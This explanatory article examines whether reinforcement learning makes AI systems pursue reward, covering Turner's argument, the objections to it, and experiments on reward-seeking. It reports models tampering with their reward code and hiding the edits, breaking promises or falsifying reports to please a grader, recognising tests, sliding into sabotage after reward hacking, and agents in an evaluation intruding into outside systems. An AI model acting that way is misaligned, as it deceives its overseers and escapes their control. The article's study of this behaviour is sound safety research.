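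An intelligent agent might also resist becoming a reward optimizer. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish could foresee that pressing the button would gradually make it stop caring about rubbish, and so leave the button alone. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end with the policy that earns the most reward, but they require the learner to explore far more than a real agent could, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon wreck itself.

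The first step of the original essay's argument was that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general statement about policy-gradient methods. The update changes the weights to make the action more probable, which does not necessarily strengthen the computations that produced it. Turner now relies on a weaker premise, that networks learn most easily by building on concepts and habits they already have. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim about neural networks and does not follow from the formula for REINFORCE.

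### Three claims of different strength

Turner later separated three claims in the essay. One is that the definition of reward does not make it the trained system's goal. The update rule is enough to establish this, since the policy with two preferences in the worked example learns from reward but has no goals.

The argument also says that reward functions, in practice, are schedules of feedback that build up certain habits rather than statements of goals. On this view, designers should ask which habits a reward function will build, not whether its maximum would be a good outcome. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that this was largely a matter of words. That earlier paper had already distinguished the training objective from whatever objective the trained system acquires, and one can call reward an objective while accepting that it acts only by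 reinforcement. Williams's theorem gives this reply some support, since the training process climbs expected reward. The wording still matters in practice if it leads people to treat the training objective as the policy's aim.

The remaining claim predicts that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't, in practice, mainly pursue reward. Most of the objections concern this prediction, and the mathematics of the update doesn't determine whether it is true.

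### Objections and replies

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, should over time favour policies that aim at reward. A system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because the two sometimes differ. Christiano also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, since human desires such as the fear of death seem to have sources besides learning from reward.

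Turner answered that this treats training as a search that ends at the policy with the highest reward, when many complications could keep real algorithms from reaching it. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, described one way this could happen. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide almost perfectly, and the agent may come to want to complete the task, to get reward, or both. If it comes to want to complete the task and then grows capable enough to understand its situation, it may avoid the actions that would teach it to want reward.

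Lukas Finnveden pointed out that Byrnes's account works well if the reward and the task diverge only when the agent seizes control of the reward, but less well if they differ slightly all the time. When people rate a system's answers, for example, the system can nearly always score a little higher by considering what the raters will like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that training also favours some policies for reasons unrelated to reward, such as penalties on large weights. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest where the scoring has many small flaws and training continues long enough for the system to exploit them.

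Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that the argument leaves out a large part of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods such as REINFORCE adjust behaviour directly, while model-based methods predict the results of possible actions and plan accordingly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches for the moves most likely to win, and its reward measures winning. Turner replied that the search relies on a network's learned evaluation of positions, so the program might be pursuing things associated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that deeper search corrects the network's errors, and that such programs will give up pieces or territory to make victory safer. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO, a widely used descendant of REINFORCE.

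Gwern thought the argument failed even there, because a model-free method can train a policy that itself tracks reward. If only the left of two levers pays, REINFORCE can train a simple network with no inputs to choose it. If the payoffs then swap, the network keeps choosing left until further training slowly undoes the habit. But if a network has a memory, is shown the rewards it has received, and is trained through many such swaps, it learns to try the other lever after a few failures, perhaps five. It keeps doing this after training has ended and its weights no longer change, much as Gallistel's rats switched levers soon after the payoffs changed.

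This example shows that a simple training rule doesn't always produce a simple policy. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the task is to find the lever that gives reward, so pursuing the task and pursuing reward lead to the same behavior. Gwern concluded that the outcome depends on details such as the training data, the environment and the amount of computing power.

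Byrnes proposed a smaller amendment, which was to say that an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward, whereas Turner said it won't. Turner partly allows for this in the essay, granting that reward can become an agent's target and that some people care about reward for its own sake. His argument from the learning rule supports Byrnes's wording well, but his own stronger wording needs further premises about what a network is likely to contain when training begins and which actions it will try.

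### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model helps show where the two sides disagree. It treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it. Predicting which patterns will gain influence therefore depends on how strongly training favours each one and how likely it was to arise, loosely as in a Bayesian calculation.

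Consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model that judges the work. Several quite different motivations would earn the maximum:

- The agent wants reward itself.
- The agent wants something in the distant future, such as a world with more paperclips, and seeks high reward so that its developers will deploy it with that aim intact.
- The agent has a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and impressing the judge, in the right proportions.

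An agent that only wants to write the program its developers asked for would do slightly worse than other agents if some tests were faulty, because it would sometimes fail a test that they pass.

Christiano's objection concerns the first part of the calculation. A pure interest in the task loses some reward whenever the scoring is flawed, so training pushes against it. That alone doesn't favor an interest in reward over the patchwork or the long-range plan, which can earn just as much. Turner's argument concerns the second part, which patterns exist early on and which ones the network can easily develop from them. Training also usually stops well short of the maximum, and a model isn't rewarded for a trick it never tries, however much reward the trick would have earned.

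Variety in training may matter a great deal to whether an agent comes to want reward. An agent that wants reward can carry this motive into an unfamiliar task and needs only to work out what will score well, while an agent with a patchwork of narrow motives may have none that fits. Turner raised a similar possibility in 2022. If an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task might strengthen only its own skills. If training uses only a few kinds of scoring, though, one narrow motive for each might be enough.

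The model compares motivations by how well they would do in a typical episode, so it is least useful if Turner is right about how training works. If each update depends heavily on the effects of earlier updates, the order of events could matter more than typical performance. An early penalty for one crude trick, for example, might keep the agent from ever discovering a subtler one.

### Turner's concession

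Unlike the robot with the reward button, which starts training with no information about reward, a language model starts reinforcement learning after being pretrained to predict a vast amount of text, including text about reinforcement learning and about AI systems that seek reward. Turner noted in 2022 that pretraining would change the computations an agent starts with, in ways the essay had not analysed.

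Turner has since withdrawn the argument that reward-seeking is unlikely because a system won't know about reward early in training. Language models already have the concept, so thoughts about reward may be influencing their choices when reinforcement learning starts, and training can strengthen those thoughts in the way the essay described. Turner adds that a model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and may act on it once it sees itself as a smart AI. Turner still holds that reward is not a system's goal by definition, and still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into a reward optimizer, but is less confident of this prediction than in 2022.

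## Tests of whether trained language models pursue reward

### Gaming the score and caring about it

When a grader, the automated process that scores a language model's output, rewards completing the task, a model that pursues task completion acts the same as one that pursues a high score. Both get full marks, so training favors neither. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a case in which completing the task and getting a high score require different behavior.

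A model's cheating on a test does not by itself show that it pursues reward. Such cheating is specification gaming, which means scoring well through an unintended solution, such as hardcoding the answers. Many researchers call this reward hacking, so it is easy to confuse with reward-seeking, which means letting beliefs about what the grader rewards guide behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to separate the two. A program trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. It gamed its specification, but it was not seeking reward, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model might see that it could hardcode the tests, judge that the grader would probably catch it, and write the program properly. That model is reward-seeking, even though its developers got the code they wanted.

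Turner's reward optimizer is a narrower idea than either, because a model can consider its grader in many decisions without ever giving up the task for reward.

A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether it pursues reward. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting higher reward, "reward" may only refer to doing well, or the model may be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing about it.

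### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner has set out what would refute the prediction that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer. Someone would have to publish a credible result showing a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
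- It acquired this preference through standard training. Nobody told it to maximise reward or fine-tuned it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

The last condition is stricter than Turner's definition. A model that always sacrificed the task for reward, but earned the reward only by producing whatever the grader liked, would meet the definition of a reward optimizer and still fail the test. The word "deceiving" is also ambiguous, since code that merely looks correct could be said to deceive a grader.

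Turner also predicts that even if such a system appears, the cause might be the stereotype of the reward-hungry AI in its pretraining text. To refute this second prediction, researchers would also have to rule out this cause, for instance by getting the same result from a model trained on no text about AI.

### An early test of tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, looked directly for reward tampering. They trained Anthropic models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. In an early task, a model could score well by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could do so by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the models a new task in which they could edit a copy of the code that computed their reward.

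A model trained on the whole series rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that could have exposed the edit. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

Turner counts the experiment as support for his prediction, and a rate of about 0.14% is far below 70%. But the models had never been rewarded for editing their reward code, so the 45 cases are evidence that learning small cheats can lead to tampering. The models also date from 2024, so the low rate is a poor guide to what much more capable models would do.

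### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI later found a way to set the grader against other people's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and the like. In one copy's documents, the grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users favour ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions:

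grader gap = rate when the grader favours them − rate when users favour them

If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A gap of zero means that the model favors neither side, and a negative gap means that it favors users. The researchers averaged results across tasks in log-odds, because a model that already uses a feature almost every time has little room to use it more. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

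Much of the design is meant to rule out other explanations. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy. The researchers put the claims in training documents rather than the prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They needed two opposed preferences because models tend to assume that different parties agree. In a preliminary experiment, they took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and fine-tuned it on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used comprehensions.

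The logic resembles that of outcome devaluation in rats, in which experimenters change how an animal regards the outcome without retraining the response.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. A method that always pointed to the grader would have failed this check.

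They then tested checkpoints, versions saved during training, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general.

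The researchers also tested honesty, since choosing quotation marks to suit a grader does no harm. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when grader rewards completion | Breaks promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
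|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent. A second evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

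Models that had learned to cheat also responded more strongly to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to game coding tests. That version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 points on average, against 33 for the unmodified model. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. Redwood had already judged that this version had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

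### Limits of the measurement

The o3 results come from a single training run without the safety training that usually follows, so they don't show how often a released model would break a promise. All the style tests and one of the two honesty tests involve coding, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning and often see what the tests check. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others. In some settings, models often failed to recall the implanted facts, and the researchers can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one side.

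Models sometimes recognise the test, which is a harder problem. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. A strongly reward-seeking model could therefore score low on a test of reward-seeking because it had inferred what the testers wanted. Implanting beliefs through documents reduces this risk but may not remove it.

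*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first outside attempt to repeat the result, did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will produce reward-seeking. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, thinks that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which is a stronger claim than these measurements support.

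Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the representation helped it score well, which is hard to learn from behaviour alone.

### The results against Turner's criteria

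Turner's first condition is that the model must choose between reward and the task. The 87% figure doesn't meet this condition, even though it exceeds the 70% threshold, because the grader there rewards completing the task and the model gives up a promise instead. The other half of the experiment comes closer. When the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leadership wants the task done, the late checkpoint keeps its promise about 91% of the time, giving up the task for what it believes will be rewarded. However, a model might also keep a promise because it values honesty, and even the early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time. Turner also asks for varied tasks, and two honesty evaluations fall far short of that.

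The o3 run meets the second condition fairly well. It used ordinary reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and the documents neither told the model to maximise reward nor showed it examples of doing so. Training without a safety stage arguably isn't standard, though. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b clearly fails this condition, since Redwood deliberately trained it to cheat.

The experiment doesn't meet the third condition, because the models changed the code they wrote or how honest they were, but not how they were scored. On some evaluations, o3 checkpoints opened or searched for the grading script in up to a third of attempts, but reading a script does not alter the reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games, one of which involved reward tampering. The law of effect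 predicts that models will learn to tamper when training rewards it. The result doesn't show that a model would aim to tamper in a task where tampering had never been rewarded.

An incident in July 2026 comes closer to that. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded these specific actions, so the agents must have derived them from a more general pursuit of high scores. That reading is reasonable, but one incident can't show how often an agent would choose reward over the task.

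No model has yet met all of Turner's conditions. His stronger prediction about causes is further from being tested, because all these models were trained on text about AI. But a model can be dangerous without meeting the conditions. Developers have reason to worry if a model's honesty depends on what it predicts the grader will reward, even if it never tampers with the reward function.

### The same act, a different lesson

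Rewarding a model for cheating can affect much more than how often it cheats. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic had used. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, none of which training had rewarded.

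The researchers then changed the training instructions to describe the cheating as acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. However, Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

Under Thorndike's law, a learner connects a response to a situation, and a model's instructions are part of the situation. In one case the model learns to cheat when its instructions imply that it shouldn't, and in the other it learns to do something it has permission to do. Both results are consistent with the law, but neither could have been predicted from it, because it doesn't specify which features of a situation a learner will carry over to new ones.

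A toy model from the research group Geodesic shows that the reward an AI earns in training can fail to determine how it behaves afterwards. The model's imaginary AI has three possible ways of thinking. One usually fails the task, while an aligned one and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training. Outside training, the misaligned one stops doing the task. Geodesic ran the model from several starting mixtures of the two successful ways of thinking, and the runs had identical training curves but led to different behaviour afterwards.

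Whichever successful way of thinking started out more probable came to dominate. In the model, each one's preference score changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the aligned way has a probability of 0.3, the misaligned way has a probability of 0.1, and both have an advantage of 0.6. Their scores then rise by 0.18 and 0.06, so the aligned way's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. Geodesic presents this as an illustration and says it doesn't prove language models behave the same way.

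Experiments with small maze-running agents give some support to Turner's view that the order of training matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then trained many of them to reach a different one. When given a choice between two objects, these agents still showed preferences from the first stage, even for features that no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the second goal's new feature. However, the agents saw only coloured shapes in a maze, so they had no concept of reward to pursue.

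### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If several motives earn the same reward, something else has to decide which one grows. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, proposes a mathematical version of the behavioral selection model in which the variety of training tasks plays that part. It sorts every attempt at a task into those where the model reasons about reward and those where it relies on a skill specific to the task. If *p* is the probability of reasoning about reward, *a* the average reward when it does so and *b* the average reward when it doesn't, then

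expected reward = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Raising *p* helps only if *a* is greater than *b*. With *p* written as log-odds, the push from training is p(1 − p)(a − b). If *p* is 0.01, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the push is only about 0.002. The other 99% of attempts use the task-specific skill, so it gets nearly all the practice. That skill may become as effective as reasoning about reward before such reasoning is common, and the push then disappears. On a single task, a habit of reasoning about reward can therefore easily stay rare even though it starts out more effective.

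Turner suggested in 2022 that different tasks all strengthen the same thoughts about reward. If they do, then in the model adding tasks speeds up the spread of reward-seeking and can change the outcome. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to prevail, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

This conclusion mainly assumes that reasoning about reward gives better results on average at the start and carries over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives do. The essay's model also assumes that learning a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeking AI do it, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. A general motive to do what the user asks also carries over well, and it competes most directly with reward-seeking. It would lose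 to reward-seeking only where graders reward something else often enough, so the argument again depends on flawed scoring. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that would also do well in training, such as pursuing whatever gets an individual action reinforced, and doesn't consider reward-seeking specially favoured among them.

### Measuring what training selects

Other researchers have borrowed from evolutionary biology to measure how traits spread in training. The Price equation relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait correlates with reproductive success. Suppose half of a population has a trait, and its members with the trait average 0.6 offspring while the rest average 0.5. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, about 54.5% of the next generation will have it (0.6/1.1). The trait can spread this way without causing the extra offspring, as long as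 it correlates with whatever does cause them.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. In a small simulated policy, the researchers rewarded only the quality of an action and varied how strongly an unrelated trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, closely following the equation. If no action displayed the trait at the start, it couldn't spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. The researchers also tested the equation on small language models.

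Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. Like the toy model, it predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

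The rise in reward-seeking during the o3 run fits this prediction but doesn't test it. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later checkpoints from one run, and the later ones had received more training. A test would have to vary the range of tasks while holding the amount of training fixed. *Physics of RL* suggests starting with small language models for which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage. Researchers would fine-tune the models to reason this way somewhat more often, train copies on one task or on many, and see whether the copies trained on more tasks need a smaller initial increase for reward-seeking to take over.
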